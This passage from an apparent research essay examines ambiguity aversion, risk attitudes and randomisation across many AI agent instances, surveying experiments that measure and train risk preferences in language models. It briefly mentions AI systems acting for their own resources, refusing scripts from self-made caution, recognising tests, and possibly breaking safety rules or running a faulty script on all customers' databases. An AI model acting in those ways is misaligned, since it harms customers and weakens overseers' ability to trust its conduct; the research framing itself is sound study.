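An earlier paper, Saito's *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2011), connected the two calculations with the timing of the coin toss. If the ball is drawn before you toss the coin, its colour can't depend on how the coin lands. The worst case must then be a single set of odds for both heads and tails, and no odds are bad for both. If you toss the coin before the draw, you face an ambiguous bet again as soon as it lands. A pessimist can then imagine that the urn favours black after heads and red after tails.

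Saito's rule gives weight δ to the more favourable value and 1 − δ to the other, so here the toss is worth 0.4 + 0.1δ. Raiffa's argument assumes that δ is 1, but people don't agree about this. In an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler that Saito discusses, 17 of the 35 ambiguity-averse participants were indifferent to a coin toss before the draw, and the other 18 included both people who liked it and people who disliked it.

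*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models an intermediate case, in which the agent believes that part of what it doesn't know is settled before it acts and the rest afterwards. Randomising may then remove only some of the effect of the ambiguity.

In the date program, someone chose the format years before any instance tossed a coin, so 0.5 is the sensible value. The same is true of a fault already in a script. The lower value makes more sense if someone, such as an attacker who reads the agent's logs, can see how the coin landed and then act. If the state is not yet settled but nothing connects it to the coin, an agent that plans for different odds after heads and tails is allowing for a correlation it has no reason to expect.

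Saito points out that Raiffa assumes you will follow the result of the coin toss. Even if randomising is a good plan, someone who slightly prefers red may not bet on black when the toss selects it.

With many instances, it hardly matters whether the maxmin agent takes the minimum before or after randomising. Suppose the agent allows every probability for "day first", and each of 100 instances tosses a fair coin to choose a format. The plan is worth 50 if the agent takes the minimum before the tosses. If it takes the minimum afterwards, the worst case averages about 46, because the coins usually split the instances almost evenly. For a single instance, the two values are 0.5 and 0. Assigning exactly half the customers to each format gives 50 either way.

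If this agent takes the minimum before the toss, it would also value one toss for all 100 instances at 50, even though the total would be 100 or 0. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) prove in *“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty* that for every ambiguity-averse measure of risk, there is some decision problem in which a randomised choice is strictly better than every fixed one. The options in such a problem can't be freely blended, as with a choice between red and black.

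### One genotype in many bodies

Evolutionary biologists study a close parallel. Many animals can carry the same genes, just as many instances can follow the same policy, and one harsh winter can affect all those animals. In 1982 Cooper and Kaplan proposed that natural selection can favour genes that leave a trait to chance, which they called adaptive coin-flipping.

Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, explains the idea with imaginary rabbits. Snow falls in half of all winters, and the rabbits can't tell in advance which ones. A white population triples in a snowy winter and stays the same size in a snowless one. For a dark population it is the other way round. Over ten winters, five of each kind, either population multiplies by 3⁵ = 243. A population that starts every winter half white and half dark doubles each time,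 so it multiplies by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If genes fixed each rabbit's colour, this balance wouldn't last, because each winter would leave more rabbits of the colour that had survived better. If every rabbit instead carries the same genes that give it an even chance of either colour, each new generation starts out balanced.

The best mix can include animals with worse prospects. If dark rabbits only double in their good winters, each can expect fewer offspring than a white rabbit, yet a population that is three-quarters white multiplies by 298, compared with 243 for an all-white one. Similarly, an instance that assumes "month first" will probably gain nothing for its own customer, so an instance that cared only about its own customer would never take that role.

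In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) work out which behaviour takes over in the long run. In their opening example, one action yields three offspring in 60% of generations and none in the rest, and the other action succeeds exactly when the first fails. A population that always takes the action that succeeds more often dies out in the first bad generation. The fastest-growing type takes that action 60% of the time, a pattern that psychologists call probability matching.

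This is the same rule the logarithmic agent followed when it chose 0.90 at a probability of 0.9, but here nobody has a utility function. Each generation multiplies the population by some factor, so the long-run growth rate depends on the product of these factors, and therefore on the average of their logarithms. In a company's rollout, gains and losses add up across customers in a single round, so this argument gives no reason to give an AI agent logarithmic utility.

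Selection favours mixing only when the animals share the risk. When each animal's luck is independent, Brennan and Lo find that selection favours every animal taking the action with the higher average. In their 60% case, such a population grows 17.6% faster per generation than the best mixed population under shared risk. Using the same framework, *The origin of risk aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) shows that correlated risk produces risk aversion and independent risk produces risk neutrality.

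Shared risk does not always favour a mix either. If snow fell in 90% of winters, Cooper's rabbits would do best if all of them were white, because a white population merely stops growing in a snowless winter. The logarithmic agent with 12.5 units from elsewhere stopped hedging for a similar reason, since a wrong choice would not leave it with nothing. Brennan and Lo's animals, however, have no offspring when they choose wrongly, so some of them must always take the unlikely action.

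A habit of hedging can also persist when the conditions that made it useful no longer hold. *To maximize or randomize?* suggests that people in an experiment with independent outcomes may match probabilities because they carry over a habit suited to shared risks. The same habit would hurt the date-converting agent if its customers' programs were unrelated. With 100 such programs, each with its own 90% chance of storing the day first, assigning ten instances to "month first" would lower the average number of correct conversions from 90 to 82 and leave the standard deviation at 3.

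## Telling from choices which kind of caution an agent has

To find out why an agent is cautious, a developer can keep the payoffs fixed, change one other feature of the situation at a time, and see which changes affect the agent's choices. It helps to measure how cautious the agent is. In the database example, where a working script gains 1 per customer, the developer can offer scripts that would lose more and more per customer if faulty, and record the largest loss at which the agent still runs the script.

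For a CARA agent that puts the chance of a fault at 0.1, this limit is

ln(10 − 9e^(−αN)) / (αN)

when all N customers share the script. For a risk-neutral maxmin agent whose highest probability of a fault is p, it is (1 − p)/p at any N. The table uses α = 0.1 and an upper end of 0.4. An agent can also have both kinds of caution, as in the last column.

| Situation | CARA Bayesian | Risk-neutral maxmin | Maxmin with CARA utility |
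|---|---|---|---|
| 1 customer, unknown odds | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 customers share a script, unknown odds | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 100 customers share a script, known 10% chance of a fault | 0.23 | 9 | 0.23 |
| 100 customers, independent errors, known 10% chance each | 6.2 | 9 | 6.2 |

Adding customers who share the script lowers the limit only for agents with concave utility, and making the errors independent raises it only for those agents. Announcing the odds raises the limit only for agents with a range of priors. The procedure therefore measures the two kinds of caution separately, without the developer having to decide in advance that an agent has one or the other.

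Another test doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function. It uses a bonus that depends on the results of two conversions. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior switches between the known and the unknown tool when the company needs one success instead of two to get the bonus, while a maxmin agent chooses the same tool in both cases.

### Other explanations for the same choices

Announcing the odds may change what a Bayesian believes, and the resulting change in its choices can look just like ambiguity aversion. For example, a risk-neutral Bayesian that privately puts the chance of a fault at 25% has a limit of 3. If the developer then announces a 10% chance, the limit rises to 9.

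One way around the problem is to ask what the agent would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the script has a fault and, separately, for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. When the stakes are small, a Bayesian's two prices add up to almost exactly 1, whatever it believes. A maxmin agent whose probabilities of a fault range from 0.05 to 0.4 would pay 0.05 for the first ticket and 0.60 for the second. These prices add up to 0.65, which is 0.35 short of 1, and that shortfall equals the width of the agent's range.

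Mentioning 100 customers also makes a task sound more important, which alone might make an agent more careful. The developer can check this by dividing each customer's gain and loss by 100. The total at stake is then the same as for one ordinary customer, so a CARA agent's limit should go back to 6.2 times the gain. If the agent is still more cautious than it was with one customer, the cause is something other than concave utility over the total.

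An agent may also refuse because it has a rule against irreversible deletions, or because it expects a gate that punishes the bold action. The developer should therefore include a script that can't lose anything, since an agent that refuses even that script isn't weighing risks.

Ties also make choices hard to interpret. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, a Bayesian with a symmetric prior is indifferent between the urns, so even a slight habit of picking the familiar option would make it choose the known urn every time. To measure a real preference, the tester has to make the known urn gradually worse until the agent switches.

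### Four urns

Experiments with people have mostly varied whether the odds are known. In Yates and Zukowski's 1976 experiment, an urn filled by a lottery ranked between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, but the averages came from different people who had chosen between different pairs of urns. Chow and Sarin found the same order in 2002.

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, had each of 142 people put a price on bets on four urns. Each urn held ten balls, red or black, and participants could choose which colour to bet on:

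- Urn 1 held five balls of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mix.
- For urn 3, a ticket drawn from a bag set the number of red balls, with every number from 0 to 10 equally likely.
- Urn 4 was all red or all black, with equal probability.

A correct bet won 2 Canadian dollars for 104 participants and 20 for the other 38. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer then drew a random offer. If the offer was higher than their price, they sold the bet at that offer, and otherwise they kept it. This procedure gives an ordinary expected-utility maximiser a reason to name the true value, but it can be less accurate for people who handle probabilities in other ways.

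The theories predict different prices:

| Theory | Predicted order |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, one draw, symmetric prior | All four equal |
| Maxmin | Urns 1, 3 and 4 equal, urn 2 lower |
| Halevy and Feltkamp's bundled draws | Urn 1, then urn 3, then urn 4 |
| Segal's two-stage theory | Urns 1 and 4 equal, urn 3 lower |

Uzi Segal's 1987 theory describes people who see the choice of mix and the draw of a ball as two separate lotteries and don't multiply the probabilities together. Urns 1 and 4 each have only one uncertain step, while urn 3 has two.

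Of the 28 people who gave urns 1 and 2 the same price, 22 also priced urns 1, 3 and 4 equally. If the two habits were unrelated, we would expect only four or five to do so. Of the 114 people who priced urns 1 and 2 differently, 113 also did not price all three urns with known odds (1, 3 and 4) equally. So at most one of the 142 people priced the urns exactly as maxmin predicts. Requiring exactly equal prices is a strict test, but 23 people did price urns 1, 3 and 4 equally, and 22 of them gave urn 2, whose odds are unknown, the same price.

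This counts against maxmin as a description of people, because maxmin implies that ambiguity-averse people have no objection to a lottery with known odds. The evidence on bundling is mixed. Among the people who weren't neutral, Halevy found two patterns that were about equally common. One matched the order that Halevy and Feltkamp predict, and the other matched the one Segal predicts.

The small prizes are also hard for the bundling account to explain. A person with logarithmic utility and total wealth W would give up only about x²/(12W) to avoid the unknown urn in two draws with a prize of x each. With wealth of $10,000, that is about 1/300 of a cent for a $2 prize and 1/3 of a cent for a $20 prize. People who state a noticeably lower price for the unknown urn must be judging the winnings separately from the rest of their wealth. They may well do so, but then the account describes a habit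 of thought rather than a sensible attitude to their total wealth.

### Bets with nothing to fear

The experiments by Jabarian and Lazarus and by Yang and Yao are a harder test of the bundling account, because the bets themselves involved two draws. In both studies, a risk-averse Bayesian with a uniform prior should have chosen the unknown urn, but many participants didn't.

These results count against the idea that people work out how risky the whole bundle is. They don't rule out a cruder habit of avoiding unknown odds, which people might have learned from cases in which one unknown made everything go wrong together. But an explanation that allows people to misapply the habit to any extent is hard to test.

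Maxmin does no better in the experiment described in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022). In that experiment, the typical Ellsberg choice conflicts with every model that forbids choosing an option when another is better in every state, including maxmin and multiplier preferences. Participants made the choice just as often as in ordinary Ellsberg experiments.

People may also be unsure how events are related. Epstein and Halevy's *Ambiguous Correlation* (2019) reports behaviour that suggests doubt about the joint distribution of several random events, as distinct from the odds of each. A test that varies the number of instances should therefore state whether their outcomes are linked. A risk-neutral maxmin agent that adds up payoffs can ignore the link because it doesn't change the expected total, but the link matters to the same agent when a bonus requires every conversion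 to succeed.

Averages across people can hide the fact that different people follow different rules, as Halevy's data show. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) therefore analyses each person separately, using an experiment in which participants divided money among three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. In a comparison treatment, participants knew that each state had a probability of one third. The same design would work for language models, and it makes just as much sense to analyse each one separately.

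### Language models and known odds

Most measurements of risk attitudes in language models use stated probabilities. In the broadest recent one, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times and found the sure amount at which each model switched options.

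Newer models were closer to risk neutrality. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in steps of a whole token. The newer models' answers also depended less on wording. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends arise because newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious than the other frontier models, and its answers varied more between runs and between versions of the prompt.

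*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also finds that frontier reasoning models are close to risk-neutral maximisers, while the choices of conversational models are harder to predict.

Risk neutrality in these tests doesn't rule out ambiguity aversion. A risk-neutral maxmin agent would value a coin toss for 20 tokens at exactly 10, since it trusts the stated odds. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score therefore doesn't show whether it is ambiguity averse.

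The benchmark also varied the size of the bet, its closest substitute for varying the number of instances. The gambles' average payoffs ranged from $10 to $10 million, and each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid the risk at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Over the same range, the share Claude Sonnet 5 gave up rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

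This is much too gradual for CARA. A CARA agent that gave up 5% at $10 would give up about 33% at $100 and 48% at $1,000, close to the maximum of 50%. It also doesn't fit CRRA with no other wealth, because that agent would give up the same share at every scale. A developer who used an α estimated from small bets to predict a model's behaviour in a large rollout would get the wrong answer.

Some models also chose differently depending on who would benefit. Kimi K3 valued the basic gamble at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person, and Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.10 and 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models showed no such difference. Telling a model that its tokens would determine something real, such as how many extra processors it received, usually made the model more cautious, if this changed its choices at all.

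In 13 more realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. Its explanations show why a cautious choice is hard to interpret. For a teachers' pension fund, it argued that a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good, which amounts to concave utility. When the gamble was over how many decisions an AI could make without human review, it argued that oversight catches mistakes the model might miss, and that the possibility of errors made the riskier framework less trustworthy. Those are doubts about whether more autonomy would be better at all, rather than risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect what produced the choice.

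### Language models and unknown odds

Fewer studies have looked at how models respond to unknown odds. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. With reasoning on, the model almost always took the known bet. Yet on gambles with stated odds, its choices closely followed expected value and showed hardly any sign of concave utility.

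This looks like the risk-neutral maxmin agent, but the result could also come from a tie-break or from the many discussions of Ellsberg's experiment in a model's training data. A choice rate near 100% doesn't measure how much chance of winning the model would give up to avoid the unknown mix. If it switched as soon as the known chance fell to 49%, its ambiguity aversion would hardly matter in practice.

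The preference also changed with mood. When Tak and colleagues prompted the model to be sad, it avoided the unknown mix slightly more. When they induced sadness by altering the model's internal activations, it avoided the unknown mix less, as sad people do.

Older models behaved differently from current ones on questions about preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic questions from psychology to 12 models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. More capable models gave more human-like answers to the six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of them, and Claude 2 to one. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational. The later trend towards calculating expected values suggests that these findings don't apply to today's models.

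A study can use Ellsberg's urns without measuring ambiguity aversion. *From Insurance to Urns* explains how ambiguity aversion differs from what one project tests, which is how sensitive models' choices are to expected utility. One of the project's studies, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o Ellsberg-style gambles at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A model's choices could respond weakly to expected utility because they are noisy, even if they don't depend on whether the odds are known.

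### Training a model to have CARA preferences

Other researchers have tried to give a model a particular attitude to risk instead of measuring the one it already has. They did so because *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that humans could pay a risk-averse AI to cooperate.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles with stakes 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time at the highest stakes. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and altering the model's internal activations to 39%. They saw similar effects in four other models but don't consider any of the methods reliable enough to be a failsafe.

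Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote short descriptions of a character with CARA preferences and α = 0.01 per dollar. They used a copy of the model with the description in its prompt as the teacher, and trained the original model to answer more like it. The training prompts were open-ended decisions, not the lettered menus of gambles used in the test.

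| Model | Safe choices before training | After training with the best description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% |

With the same descriptions left in the prompt, all four models scored about 85% to 88%. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, by contrast, reports that further training could give models a chosen utility function but in-context prompting could not. Dhoot and colleagues' descriptions include the utility formula and an instruction to write out the calculation, which may explain some of the difference.

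A high score doesn't establish that a model has CARA preferences. In one test question, an agent with $70,000 chooses between two gambles. The first has a 14% chance of losing everything and otherwise gains $28,000, while the second has a 22% chance of losing everything and otherwise gains $890,000. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes the first, because the possible loss weighs so heavily that the gains hardly matter. An agent that only minimised its chance of ruin would make the same choice.

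Questions close to the point of indifference separate the two kinds of caution. The trained Gemma-4-31B answered without calculating and was too cautious on every such question. It also turned down more good bets than it had before training, so it had apparently learned to be cautious without learning how cautious to be.

The caution also carried over unevenly to other goods. With the best description, Gemma-4-12B's rate of CARA choices rose from 19% to 75% for hours of computing time, from 23% to 57% for a user's money, and from 16% to 32% for lives saved. The wording of the description may be part of the reason, since under it the model should be cautious with its own resources but follow users' preferences with theirs. The test still counts only the CARA choice as correct.

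This transfer is the one that matters in a rollout like the database example. The gains and losses there affect customers, so a model that has learned to protect its own budget may still run the script.

Training had the consistent side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. General knowledge scores barely changed, but the models agreed less often with evidential decision theory. Dhoot and colleagues consider this drop in agreement helpful, because an agent that treats its choice as evidence about its copies may drift towards risk neutrality over many independent gambles. But when the copies share a fault, a risk-averse agent is cautious because it thinks about them, so the same change could make it bolder.

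### An experiment with instances

None of these studies varied how many instances follow the same policy or whether their outcomes depend on the same unknown, and a brief search found none that did. The nearest work, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), asks models whether they would approve of shutting down a deployment and handing its work to an identical one or to an unrelated one, but it includes no gambles. The answers are evidence about whether a model regards other instances as itself, which could affect whether it values the total across instances.

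The missing experiment would present a model with the four situations in the first table, test each with increasingly large possible losses, and repeat every question many times. It would need the controls described above, including the tickets, the script with no possible loss, and the version with 100 customers at a hundredth of the stakes. The number of customers should range from one to at least a million, because frontier models' caution rose so slowly with the size of the bet.

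The experiment should describe a rollout to 100 customers in two ways. In one, a single instance decides for all of them. In the other, 100 instances receive the same prompt and each decides for one customer. An agent that values the total and chooses a policy for all instances has the same limit in both cases. If adding customers makes a model more cautious only when it decides for everyone, it has concave utility but either ignores the other instances' customers or treats its own choice as separate from theirs, so in a real rollout it would behave like an agent with a single customer.

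The models that Dhoot and colleagues trained would make good first subjects because their intended α is known. Suppose all the instances share one budget, and a working script adds $1 to it for each customer. With α = 0.01 and a 10% chance of a shared fault, the largest acceptable loss per customer should be about $8.60 for one customer, $1.90 for 100 and 23 cents for 1,000. If the errors are independent, the limit should stay at about $8.60 regardless of the number of customers. The payoffs have to go to the agents' own budget, since the description doesn't require them to be cautious with anyone else's.

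### From prompts to deployment

This kind of experiment can rule out explanations for how a model behaves on the prompts tested. If announcing the odds had no effect on a model's limit or its prices for the two tickets, there would be no reason to attribute a set of priors to it in that setting.

Extending the result to other settings is much harder, even when only the prompt changes. Dhoot and colleagues also used Zhang and colleagues' methods to train models on menus of gambles. When they removed the menu and let these models divide a budget freely, the models often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget on the gamble. In the Qwen family, the models trained on character descriptions handled such format changes better, averaging 90% and 95% over four kinds of change, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained models. They had no such advantage in the Gemma family.

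Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise caution that risk preferences estimated from choices between two portfolios may not describe how a model behaves elsewhere. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between their lotteries may not predict riskier conduct by agents, such as breaking safety rules. A model may also recognise that it is in an experiment.

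Having a model act through its tools is a test closer to deployment than asking which option it would choose. A company could give an agent a real script and databases that the company could lose without serious harm, and vary the number of customers listed in the task notes as sharing the script.

Even then, the notes would include a fact that deployed instances often lack. An instance asked to convert one customer's database may not be told that 99 other instances have the same request. A model could respond to the number of customers exactly as a CARA agent should in every test and still run a faulty script on all 100 databases, because its task didn't mention the other customers.
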